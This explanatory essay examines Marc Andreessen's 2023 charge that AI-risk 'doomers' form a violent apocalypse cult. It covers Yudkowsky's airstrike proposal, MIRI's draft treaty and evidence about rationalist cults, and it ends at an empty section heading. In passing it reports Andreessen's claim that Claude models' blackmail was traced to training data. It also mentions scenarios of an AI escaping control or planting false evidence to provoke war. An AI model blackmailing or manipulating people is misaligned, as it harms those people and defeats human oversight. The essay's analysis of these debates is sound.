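# Marc Andreessen's charge that AI doomers are a cult calling for violence

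## What did Andreessen write, and what was he answering?

*Why AI Will Save the World* is an essay by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, which his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published on its website on 6 June 2023. In nearly 7,000 words, Andreessen argues that artificial intelligence will improve almost everything people care about, and he answers five fears about it. His answer to the largest fear, that AI could kill everyone, caused a lasting dispute. He writes that people who hold this fear have formed an apocalypse cult, and that their position already includes calls for physical violence.

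He calls these people "doomers", a usually dismissive name for those who think advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. The researchers, writers and campaigners who work to reduce such risks mostly call their field AI safety. They disagree widely about how large the risk is and what anyone should do, which matters because Andreessen's charge is against a group.

Andreessen helped create Mosaic, an early web browser, as a student at the University of Illinois, and later co-founded the browser company Netscape and then Andreessen Horowitz. When he wrote the essay, the firm had invested heavily in AI. Time reported in a 2023 profile, drawing on a count by the news site The Information, that the firm had backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. Its investments included OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to the profile, Andreessen was also using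 his prominence to oppose regulation that might constrain such companies.

### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Elon Musk.

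Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, because he thought its request did not go far enough. Yudkowsky is a self-taught theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. He had warned for many years that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone. On 29 March he published an article in Time, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down", calling for a worldwide shutdown backed by force.

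On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this one too. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who had just left Google to speak freely, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement contained no policy, so a person could sign it while opposing both the six-month pause and Yudkowsky's shutdown.

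Andreessen's essay came out a week later. He told the technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, that he wrote it because of the effect all this was having on politicians. He could have tolerated a "hysterical freakout" as a matter of opinion, but it had reached Washington and Brussels, along with demands for new laws.

### Baptists and bootleggers

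Before he discusses particular fears about AI, Andreessen sorts the people who want it regulated. He borrows a distinction economists draw between two groups that gained from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society. Bootleggers made fortunes selling illegal liquor once the legal trade had gone.

In Andreessen's version, the Baptists of AI are the true believers in existential risk: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." The bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from startups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail," but he says it left the same banks much larger.

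The two categories overlap, because Andreessen adds that anyone who draws a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. He names universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets as the funders. The essayist Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one of the links in this passage to a Stanford page. He found researchers already employed there who had looked into AI and reported many benefits and some causes for concern, and he called Andreessen's description of such people a lie.

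Andreessen ends the passage by saying that it is not enough to impugn people's motives and that he will consider the arguments on their merits.

### The case against extinction risk

"AI Risk #1: Will AI Kill Us All?" opens with Prometheus, Frankenstein and the Terminator films as evidence that the fear of our own inventions is old and deep. Andreessen's main argument is that it is a "category error" to think AI will decide to kill humanity, because this ascribes to a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have. Animals and people fight for survival because evolution shaped them to, he writes, whereas AI is "math – code – computers", which people build, own and control. He says it has no goals, wants nothing, and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

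In much of the AI safety literature, the worry is that a very capable system could do enormous harm while pursuing a goal its makers specified badly, which would not require the machine to come alive. Thompson raised the best-known example, an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips. Andreessen replied that the story was contradictory, since a system clever enough to escape every human control would not be so stupid as to care only about paperclips. Thompson then asked whether Andreessen was also separating intelligence from motivation by expecting a brilliant machine with no drives at all. Andreessen did not really answer. He likened the doomers' theory to the Marxist idea of false consciousness and said that existing chatbots already reason well about morality. His objection to the paperclip story also assumes that greater intelligence brings better goals, which is the point in dispute.

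His other objection is about method. In the essay, he asks what the testable hypothesis is and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says the answer is mostly just that he can't prove catastrophe won't happen. It is fair to ask this of people who want drastic laws, but the same demand applies to him. When Thompson asked what would change his mind, Andreessen said he would be alarmed if an AI began to do devious things it had decided on for itself, such as building its own chip plants or hiring a hitman to kill him. Someone who fears a sudden loss of control would say that such evidence would come too late to be useful.

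### How one article became a movement's position

Andreessen brings up airstrikes and nuclear war after the category error argument and before he demands a testable hypothesis. He returns to violence afterward, when he turns to motives. He never names Yudkowsky in the section, but his links follow the order of his text closely enough to show what he had in mind. His phrase about a ban on AI development appears to be based on a New York Times report about the pause letter, although the letter asked for only a six-month pause, and only on the most powerful systems. His mention of airstrikes on data centers is based on Yudkowsky's article in Time. The link for nuclear war goes to a hostile commentator's post on the blog MishTalk about "lunatics" willing to risk one.

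From there the claim grows as the section goes on:

1. Andreessen introduces the true believers, some of whom, he notes, are innovators of the technology. "These actors" are arguing for restrictions that range from a ban up to airstrikes and nuclear war. One man's proposal is now the far end of a range that the believers hold between them.
2. In the next sentence the range has gone. "They" argue that, since nobody can rule out catastrophe, precaution may require large amounts of violence and death. All the believers now share a single argument. Governments have also dropped out of it, so that a reader cannot tell who would be using the force.
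3. A paragraph later "these Baptists' position" is "already calling for physical violence". The word "may" has disappeared, and what Yudkowsky wanted states to be willing to do has become a present demand.
4. Andreessen then widens the subject to "AI risk" as a whole, which he calls a cult, and remarks that cults have trouble staying clear of violence and death. At this point the expectation of violence follows from the type of group, and he needs no quotation to support it.
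5. Finally he copies out a definition of millenarianism, the belief in an imminent and total transformation of the world, and inserts AI examples in brackets. Among the events that believers supposedly look to are "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI". The nuclear war of the earlier sentence has acquired a target.

Jacobs wrote in the margin that Yudkowsky is "scarcely a typical critic of AI", and noticed that a few lines later Andreessen treats Yudkowsky's extremity as characteristic of the critics' position. Jacobs has no stake in defending the doomers, since he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

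Andreessen's charge is partly defensible. Yudkowsky had done much to found the field and had published in one of the best-known magazines in the world, and a group that includes him does literally contain views "ranging" as far as his. But Hinton, who had not signed even the pause letter, belongs to the same group of believers, and Andreessen links to the report of Hinton's departure from Google in the same paragraph.

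### Three explanations of motive

Because the position is so unscientific and so extreme, and because it is calling for violence, Andreessen says he will do something he would "normally not do" and question the motives of those who hold it. The violence claim therefore has work to do in the essay: it is part of his licence for everything that follows. (He had called the bootleggers "manipulative and venal" a page or two earlier, so the reluctance is hard to credit.)

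He first accuses some doomers of vanity. When Robert Oppenheimer agonised over his part in building the atomic bomb, the mathematician John von Neumann is supposed to have said that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". Andreessen applies the remark to those who build or fund AI while warning that it may end the world, and advises readers to watch their actions and ignore their words. The accusation is somewhat plausible for executives who signed the May statement and went on building AI, but less so for Hinton, who gave up his job.

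Andreessen next writes that there is now a whole profession of AI safety experts, AI ethicists and risk researchers, and that "they are paid to be doomers". If that is a reason to discount their views, readers should also discount his essay against AI regulation, because he invests in AI startups. Thompson raised this conflict of interest at the start of their interview, saying that he mostly avoided venture capitalists as guests because they find it hard not to argue for their own investments.

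Andreessen's last explanation is that AI risk has become a cult, which he says everyone in the Bay Area can see. California has produced thousands of cults, he writes, and he mentions the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family. He says this one has drawn in industry experts and wealthy donors, including, until recently, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In his view, its members have no secret knowledge that would justify their extremism and have whipped themselves into a frenzy. His links here lead mostly to one small part of the AI safety world. One goes to a personal account of life in and around MIRI, posted on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writings. Another, beside a remark about the cult's "creative and fascinating" literature, goes to Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel.

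These explanations are hard to reconcile. A person who issues warnings for credit or a salary need not believe them, whereas a cult member believes them too strongly, and Andreessen had already said that his Baptists would pass a polygraph. Jacobs complains that shouting about a cult doesn't answer the question in the section's title. That is a little unfair, because the arguments from category error and testability do answer it, whether or not they are good. But the three motives add nothing to those arguments.

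### What he has said since

In his mid-2023 interviews, Andreessen kept up the charge that AI doomers are a cult more than the charge that they call for violence. He and Thompson discussed AI risk at length without mentioning airstrikes. Andreessen called *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the doomers' "catechism", and described them as a totalizing utopian or apocalyptic movement like communism and Nazism. He also gave another reason for ignoring inventors who issue warnings, saying that nuclear physicists had been superb at physics but "catastrophically bad" at predicting what their work would do to society.

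The airstrikes did come up in Andreessen's three-hour conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman. TwinMind's *Marc Andreessen*, an automated summary of the conversation, lists concern about military strikes on data centers near the beginning and the comparison with apocalypse cults later. Andreessen also debated the writer Sam Harris, who takes extinction risk seriously, in *Debating the Future of AI*, an episode Harris (2023) released on 28 June. According to Summify's automated summary, Andreessen again called the idea of extinction risk a category error and a superstition.

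That October, in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Andreessen answered the accusation of killing with one of his own. He wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and that deaths a prevented AI could have averted were a form of murder. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November, Andreessen posted angrily and at length about the doomer movement, as Lichtenberg (2023) reported in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*.

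His more recent statements are milder in tone, at least as his hosts and his firm describe them. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, from August 2025, he still said that AI is best understood as code. In *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*, which his firm, a16z, posted on 3 April 2026, he said that both utopians and doomers expect change to come too fast. He has also made a new criticism, that doomers helped teach AI the behavior they feared. By his account, Anthropic had traced blackmail by its Claude models to doomer writing in their training data. He now has a formal role in policy as well, as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS.

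In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) described the 20-year-old suspect as an AI doomer. Others quickly linked doomer ideas to violence, as Andreessen had three years before. NonZero Newsletter quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, saying of the doomers' ideas that "they do have consequences", and reports a similar reaction from the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. Searches turned up no comment on the attack from Andreessen, though he may have made one on X or in a long interview.

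## Did Yudkowsky call for violence?

In his March 2023 article, Yudkowsky asked governments to be willing to use military force to stop a country from training very powerful AI. He did not call for an immediate attack or for private individuals to use force. Whether this was a call for violence depends partly on how "violence" is defined and partly on details that Andreessen left out.

### The proposal in Time

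Yudkowsky thought that making a superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years, so a six-month pause was of little use to him. In Time he set out what he thought governments would have to do instead:

1. Halt all new large training runs, the long computations in which developers produce an AI model. The halt would be worldwide, with no end date and no exemption for governments or militaries.
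2. Shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the specialized chips on which those runs take place.
3. Put a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and lower it over the years as better methods get more out of the same chips.
4. Track every GPU sold, and make international agreements at once so that the banned work does not move abroad.
5. If intelligence shows that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".
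6. Say openly in diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers will accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

In the fifth measure, the force would be used by states. Nothing could have triggered it in 2023, because a data center is rogue only if it defies a moratorium, and no moratorium existed. Once one did, the countries sending the aircraft would already have closed their own large clusters. The target is a building full of chips, but people work in such buildings, and Yudkowsky does not mention them in the passage.

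Yudkowsky says very little about the legal basis for a strike. An agreement binds only the countries that sign it, and he names no authority for attacking one that has not signed. He also lists no sanctions or warnings that should come before the strike. He accepts an enormous risk, which he explicitly ranks below the risk from AI.

Andreessen's "airstrikes on datacenters" therefore fairly describes one clause but omits its conditions. His "nuclear war" is an exaggeration with some basis. Yudkowsky was prepared to risk a nuclear war but did not argue for one, much as a government that promises to defend an ally risks a world war without arguing for it. But "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" has no basis in the article. The airstrike is conventional, and the nuclear weapons in the sixth measure are those that the other side might fire back. The phrase also makes the target too broad, since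 almost all AI, including the products of companies Andreessen invests in, was unregulated in 2023.

### Where the nuclear strikes came from

The most likely source is Yudkowsky's February 2023 appearance on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, a few weeks before the article. He told the hosts that he expected AI to kill everyone, and one of them asked why countries could not agree to be careful. Yudkowsky answered that this would be a lot harder than controlling nuclear weapons, and wondered what a world that had managed it would look like. He asked how the United States and China would come to sign a treaty by which "they would both use nuclear weapons against Russia" if Russia built too large a GPU cluster.

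Yudkowsky was imagining an outcome he thought was out of reach, and a host then asked whether all hope was lost. Still, the treaty he imagined does provide for nuclear strikes over a GPU cluster, and he offered it as part of a world in which humanity survives. On 1 April, three days after the Time article, he retracted the remark on Twitter. He wrote that he had not remembered saying it and had been improvising, not proposing a policy, and said, "I recant and apologize for that phrasing and example."

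Andreessen's essay appeared two months after that. There is no evidence that he had heard the podcast, and he may have conflated "airstrike" with "nuclear exchange". Either way, he attributed to a whole movement something that its most extreme member had never proposed or had already withdrawn.

Yudkowsky's own account is incomplete. His essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), written in April after the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home, calls "nuking datacenters" a fabricated quotation. He did not use those two words, and he is right that a conventional missile would be enough. But he does not mention the Bankless remark, which a commenter quoted below the essay. He makes the same complaint about "bombing datacenters", with less reason, because destroying a data center by airstrike is bombing it. The phrase does, however, omit that the bombing would enforce a ban already in place.

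### Law and the force behind it

Yudkowsky first replied to the charge, also on Twitter in 2023, that critics were punishing him for being candid. He said he had learned from George Orwell and the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein that politics rests on force and that an honest writer admits it. He argued that people who defy a law go to jail, and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. Likewise, an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He said he had stated the harm his treaty could involve so that opponents could argue it was too great. He thought calling the treaty "violence" avoided that argument and might even encourage real terrorism.

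He then distinguished lawful from unlawful force, without claiming that lawful force is always right or unlawful force always wrong. For instance, he thinks many restrictions on building homes are bad laws, but he would not endorse shooting a city councilor who enforces them. He says a gunman who claimed the councilor had been violent first would be misusing language. People who say they oppose violence do not usually mean that they want to abolish the police.

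Yudkowsky does not seem to have invented this narrow sense of "violence" to defend his airstrike proposal. In February 2023 he had posted that people who work on AI alignment never advocate violence. In a follow-up he explained that by violence he meant individuals initiating force, and that he would in principle support military action to shut down laboratories working on superpathogens.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, defended him along similar lines that spring. He argued that people ordinarily use "call for violence" to mean a call for unlawful acts, for launching a war or for some other imminent attack. Critics, he said, were confusing a willingness to strike as a last resort to enforce an international agreement with a call to strike now. The threat is meant to deter anyone from building the data center, just as the police's readiness to shoot bank robbers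 is meant to deter robbery. His reading of the fifth measure is sound, although the words "last resort" are his and not the article's.

Mowshowitz shares most of Yudkowsky's fears, with less confidence, but he had reservations about the presentation and would have left out the two sentences that everyone quoted. He also thought that Yudkowsky had answered at least two hypothetical questions online in ways that were wrong and unwise to publish. John Alioto, an engineer who has worked at Microsoft and Google, went much further in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a debate held after the attack on Altman's property. He argued that the wording in Time was violent rhetoric and had helped create the moment. Shapira, the host, completely disagreed and thinks the wording clarifies how any strictly enforced treaty has to work.

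One remark in the 2023 reply weakens the defense that the strike was only conditional. Yudkowsky wrote that, to his mind, threatening such things and never having to do them is not very different morally from doing them. If so, he has to defend the strike itself.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky explains more exactly what he means by lawful force. He starts from a line by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. As a child, he took it to mean that government is simply violence. He now thinks the force of a well-run state is different, because it comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn, and they can avoid it by obeying. He admits that a bullet makes the same hole when a man in uniform fires it, and that the rules may be terribly unjust. But people who live under them, he argues, can at least keep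 out of harm's way, which they cannot do when anyone might attack them. He says the force behind an AI ban should likewise be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He also argues, separately, that attacks by individuals would not stop AI.

His test case is North Korea, which he takes to have around 50 nuclear bombs. Suppose it steals chips and builds a data center that nobody monitors:

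- The United States and China tell it, sincerely, that they are terrified, and that they will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shuts the site down.
- If diplomacy fails, they carry out the strike.
- North Korea might then use its nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky doubts that it would, since it would expect to come off badly, but he does not think that fear of this should protect the data center. The allies would otherwise be letting one country wreck an arrangement that keeps everyone on Earth alive.

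He wants the allies to spell this out in advance because countries have started wars by misjudging what others would fight over. One of his examples is Hitler, who he says misread Britain's polite warnings over Poland because he did not let professional diplomats explain them. A commenter replied that Hitler did consult his foreign minister, who was convinced that the British were bluffing. That version is less helpful to Yudkowsky's argument, because a government can understand a threat and still not believe it.

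The essay makes a good case that a treaty backed by air power is different in kind from a firebomb thrown at a house. But predictable force is not necessarily legitimate. A protection racket is predictable too, since a shopkeeper can avoid trouble by paying. Tax collectors differ from racketeers because the state has some accepted authority over the taxpayer, and it is not obvious who has that authority over North Korea. A reader in Russia raised a related problem, saying that the authorities there write laws everyone is bound to break, so nobody can stay safe by obeying. Yudkowsky had limited his description to well-run states, but his treaty would have to work among the others as well.

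### Countries outside the agreement

Members of the AI safety community saw this problem within days of the Time article. Defenders said that Yudkowsky was only describing how to enforce a treaty, but others pointed out that his airstrike would hit a country that never joined it. Most treaties bind only their members, and the usual penalty for breaking one is a sanction or the risk that the other side will also stop complying. One participant asked whether supporters would bomb an American data center if China and Russia accepted the plan and the United States refused. The article's wording implies that they should be willing to do so.

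Yudkowsky conceded much of this in 2023. He agreed that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to announce that it would strike a country outside it. But he replied that a plan requiring every country on Earth to volunteer would be worse, because it would be impossible. He did not expect governments to adopt his plan either. He expected everyone to die, and was describing what it would take to avoid that.

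He cited as a precedent Israel's air raid of June 1981 on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He said that without the raid, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Osirak shows that a state might bomb a facility to stop a technology it fears, but it is close to the worst legal precedent he could have picked. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Iraq had also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel had not, so the raid was not a case of treaty members disciplining an outsider. And unlike Russia or North Korea, Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

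The fullest criticism on grounds of prudence came from a contributor to an online forum for effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and takes extinction risk seriously. The contributor imagined Xi Jinping giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley, and put the chance of compliance below one percent. The contributor argued that giving in would invite more threats, so the United States would more likely hide its data centers and speed up its research, with less care for safety. China would then have to back down or start a war that might turn nuclear, and the danger from AI would be no smaller.

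An ultimatum from a coalition of states differs from one issued by a single rival, particularly if the coalition's members have already given up the technology. The author answered that a nuclear-armed country that stays outside the coalition puts everyone back in the same position. That seems right, at least for Russia.

The same post contained three further objections:

- A world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have many gentler options, such as cutting off a country's chip supply or spending trillions on safety research.
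- It would be wrong to bomb a small country like Uganda for building a medical AI in breach of a treaty it had never signed.
- A hostile AI could exploit the policy by planting false evidence of a hidden cluster in Russia, much as mistaken claims about weapons of mass destruction preceded the invasion of Iraq.

The author granted that the plan might make sense for someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that catastrophe is almost certain, but said most of the forum's readers put the odds much lower. Much of the disagreement depends on that estimate. The post is also evidence against Andreessen's "they", because it shows that people who feared extinction from AI were publicly criticizing the airstrike proposal two months before he attributed it to all of them.

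### What MIRI's draft treaty allows

Yudkowsky's institute has since helped turn the idea into legal text. One version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a revised version that November in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, and acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Article XII, headed "Protective Actions", covers the use of force.

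| | Time, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Allied states | Any member state |
| Trigger | Intelligence that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster | Credible evidence that any state or other actor is working toward superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to |
| Steps before force | None listed | Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency |
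| Means | Airstrike | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, military action against hardware and facilities |
| Limits | None listed | Proportionate force, less harm to civilians where practical, no annexation or regime change, an end once the threat has gone |
| Nuclear retaliation | An accepted risk | Not mentioned in the article |

The agreement still includes the airstrike, but adds conditions that were missing in 2023. Like Yudkowsky, Scher and colleagues favor stating the threat openly, arguing that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit and that a clear deterrent works better. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as a whole as a way to avoid war. States that grasped the danger might otherwise attack one another, and the agreement would give them alternatives, such as ways to verify compliance and settle disputes. The summary adds that members would not have to enforce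 the ban on non-members, but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* does not meet the objection about countries that never signed, because Article XII expressly covers them. It also continues to cover members that withdraw, which must give a year's notice and surrender their large chip clusters. The rules apply to clusters above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and which MIRI compares to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. Owning such a cluster would not justify an attack without evidence of work aimed at superintelligence, but the draft treats any unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits as having that aim.

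Both drafts cite the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter as legal authority, and say that the speed of the threat may require states to act first. Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The precedents that Scher and colleagues list for Article XII include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but not Osirak. Members would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but countries outside the agreement would not.

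After any use of force, an Executive Council would judge whether it had been necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. That is more of a safeguard than anything in the Time article, though perhaps a weak one against the countries most likely to act. The Council would at first include only the United States and China and would decide by unanimous consent, so either could presumably block a finding against its own airstrike. The earlier draft gave the task to a council of fifteen countries voting by majority.

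## Is the AI safety community an apocalypse cult?

"Apocalypse cult" is wrong as a description of everyone who fears extinction from AI. It fits one circle in Berkeley, California, around 2017 better, and a few small groups on the edge of that circle better still. Andreessen treats all these people as one group, and his main evidence is a definition from Wikipedia.

### The bracketed definition

The AI terms that Andreessen adds to Wikipedia's account of millenarianism fit it poorly in most places.

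| What millenarians believe, in the definition | What Andreessen inserts | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A fundamental transformation of society is coming | "the arrival of AI" | Yes, but he believes this too |
| Afterward all things will be changed | "AI utopia, dystopia, and/or end of the world" | It covers nearly every outcome, so it could hardly fail to fit |
| Only dramatic events can change the world | Bans, airstrikes and nuclear strikes, which would "prevent AI" | No, because these events would stop the transformation |
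| A devout group will bring about the change or survive it | Nothing | Not in Yudkowsky's forecast, where everyone dies |
| A purified world will follow | "AI bans" | No, since a ban would leave the world much as it is |
| Believers will be rewarded | Being "acknowledged to have been correct all along" | Barely, since nobody would be left to acknowledge it |

The third row is the most damaging, because millenarians look forward to the great change, while the people Andreessen calls doomers want to prevent it. As for the reward, Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #15*, his newsletter from the week of Andreessen's essay, passes on Yoshua Bengio's reminder that most people with this fear badly want to be convinced they are wrong. The "nuclear strikes" may come from Yudkowsky's withdrawn remark on Bankless after all, because Andreessen links to a recording of that interview just before the definition.

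The historian Norman Cohn gave a stricter definition in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), his study of medieval sects. Cohn's millenarians await a salvation that is collective, earthly, imminent, total and miraculous, meaning that supernatural powers help to bring it about. Extinction would be collective, earthly and total, and many who fear it think it is near. But it is the opposite of salvation, and AI researchers who worry about superintelligence expect extinction to come from ordinary engineering.

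An essay from the Social Science Research Council defends the comparison. It calls the doomers' superintelligence "quasi-magical" and sets their warnings beside a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the apocalypse. So many failed predictions are a reason to be wary of anyone who announces the end of the world. But they are weaker evidence about the AI forecast, because most came from religious traditions and had nothing to do with how machines are trained. The list also couldn't include a correct prediction, because no one would be left to record it.

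Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found closer parallels in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), but chiefly among AI enthusiasts. He studied roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who hoped people would leave their bodies behind by copying their minds into machines. Geraci compared this hope with Jewish and Christian hopes for a new world and purified bodies.

Andreessen's own essay also sounds religious in places. He promises every child a tutor offering "the machine version of infinite love", and says that if machines replaced all human labor the result would be a "material utopia". PostModernConservative's *Marc Andreessen's salvific theology & his demonology* interprets AI in his writing as a saving power. Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religion, uses the term "progressive millennialism" for movements that expect steady improvement to end in a perfected world,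 and contrasts it with catastrophic millennialism. Andreessen could object that his predictions rest on economics and that sounding religious doesn't make them false, but the people he criticizes could defend their own predictions in the same way.

### What makes a group a cult?

Many scholars of religion write of "new religious movements" rather than "cults", because the public mostly uses "cult" for groups it dislikes. Those who keep the word usually focus on how a group treats its members rather than on what it believes about the future. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, for example, looked for a leader whom members come to worship, coercive methods of changing their minds, and exploitation of followers by those at the top, but not for the expectation of a catastrophe.

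Popular tests are looser. The website Clearer Thinking has a questionnaire for spotting harmful cults, and one criterion is whether a group discourages members from reading what outsiders say about it. On Clearer Thinking's podcast, the host guessed that people associate five to ten traits with cults and start calling a group "cult-y" when it has three or four. He thought the rationalist community, the circle around Yudkowsky's writings and LessWrong, obviously had at least one of these traits, because its members strongly hold beliefs that most of society does not share.

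Andreessen expects violence from cults, although he grants that many are harmless. Most groups that expect the end of the world never hurt anyone. Wessinger's *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000) compares several that ended in bloodshed. In some, such as the Peoples Temple at Jonestown, internal troubles threatened the members' central goal. Others were attacked from outside, as the Branch Davidians were at Waco, and a few held revolutionary beliefs that called for fighting. The sociologist John R. Hall also stressed escalating conflict between a group and its opponents. If they are right, apocalyptic belief is a poor predictor of violence unless the group is also isolated, dependent on a leader or convinced it is under siege. Public hostility can strengthen that conviction, which is one reason to be careful with the word "cult".

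### Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

The most substantial evidence Andreessen links to is a memoir by a former insider. Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, describes her time as a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute from 2015 to 2017. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected group that ran workshops on thinking more clearly. Taylor says people were already worrying that MIRI was a cult when she arrived, and that this didn't seem important to her then. Much of what she saw later would worry most readers:

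- MIRI's task, as she understood it, was to work out a theory of safe AI faster than the rest of the world combined could build the unsafe kind. Several people said the world would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky.
- MIRI told its researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. Someone also discouraged Taylor from publishing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, on the grounds that an open discussion would bring it sooner.
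- Colleagues practiced "debugging", a kind of amateur psychological work on each other's minds. Senior people did this to junior people more than the reverse.
- The head of CFAR complained that a critic was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head", so that the community would no longer agree on its leaders. Taylor and some friends found this "culty". The head of CFAR said years later that she had been worried about one-sided criticism.

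In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break, which involved psychedelic drugs, and spent one to two weeks in a hospital. She knew of at least three other people in the immediate circle who had been in psychiatric institutions.

Andreessen could have used her account to fill the blank in his definition. A small group that thinks the future depends on it, and that nobody else is really trying, does resemble "the devout and dedicated". He doesn't make this argument, though it is better than any he put in brackets.

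Taylor herself does not think "cult" is the main way to understand what went wrong. She thinks ordinary corporations often damage their employees' minds too, and she does not regret choosing MIRI over Google or academia. She also says that San Francisco startup culture regularly produces cult-like structures, which makes her account awkward for a venture capitalist to cite. A psychiatrist who knew the community replied that most of the breakdowns involved people in a breakaway circle that was hostile to MIRI and distrusted psychiatry. People close to that circle disputed this, and an outsider can't easily tell who is right.

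The evidence is mixed on Clearer Thinking's test about outside information. Taylor kept quiet for about four years, largely out of fear. But she then posted her account on LessWrong, the community's own forum, and people from MIRI and CFAR discussed it with her in the comments.

### Later writing by rationalists

In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan (2025) takes the existence of rationalist cults for granted. Brennan is a member of the community and counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, including two whose members thought they were dealing with demons. Authorities have linked one group, the Zizians, to several deaths. According to Brennan, rationalist groups tend to do well when they deal with the outside world, for instance by learning to program or writing papers for the public, and tend to go wrong when members spend their time in very long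 conversations about psychology and the group itself.

This fits the scholarship better than Andreessen's theory does. If fear of AI alone made a group dangerous, the groups that write papers about AI should be as troubled as the ones that talk all night about their members' minds. Brennan has also suggested that rationalism attracts people who distrust authority and like knowing things that others don't. Sociologists call the social world of such people the "cultic milieu", and it produces small sects. The wider community may not be a cult, but it has been an easy place for cults to form.

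Some criticism from people close to the AI safety community is harsher. Barnett, who is more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists, wrote in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that some reactions he had met among them "frankly resemble the behavior of a cult", and that he had seen much less of this ten years earlier.

Members' denials that they belong to a cult are of limited use as evidence. A commenter on *No, Rationalism Is Not a Cult*, a defense posted on LessWrong, pointed out that Mormons don't think they belong to a cult either. The commenter also thought that almost every group shows one or two warning signs of a cult, and that the reader's employer probably shows more than the Mormons do.

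### The people outside this circle

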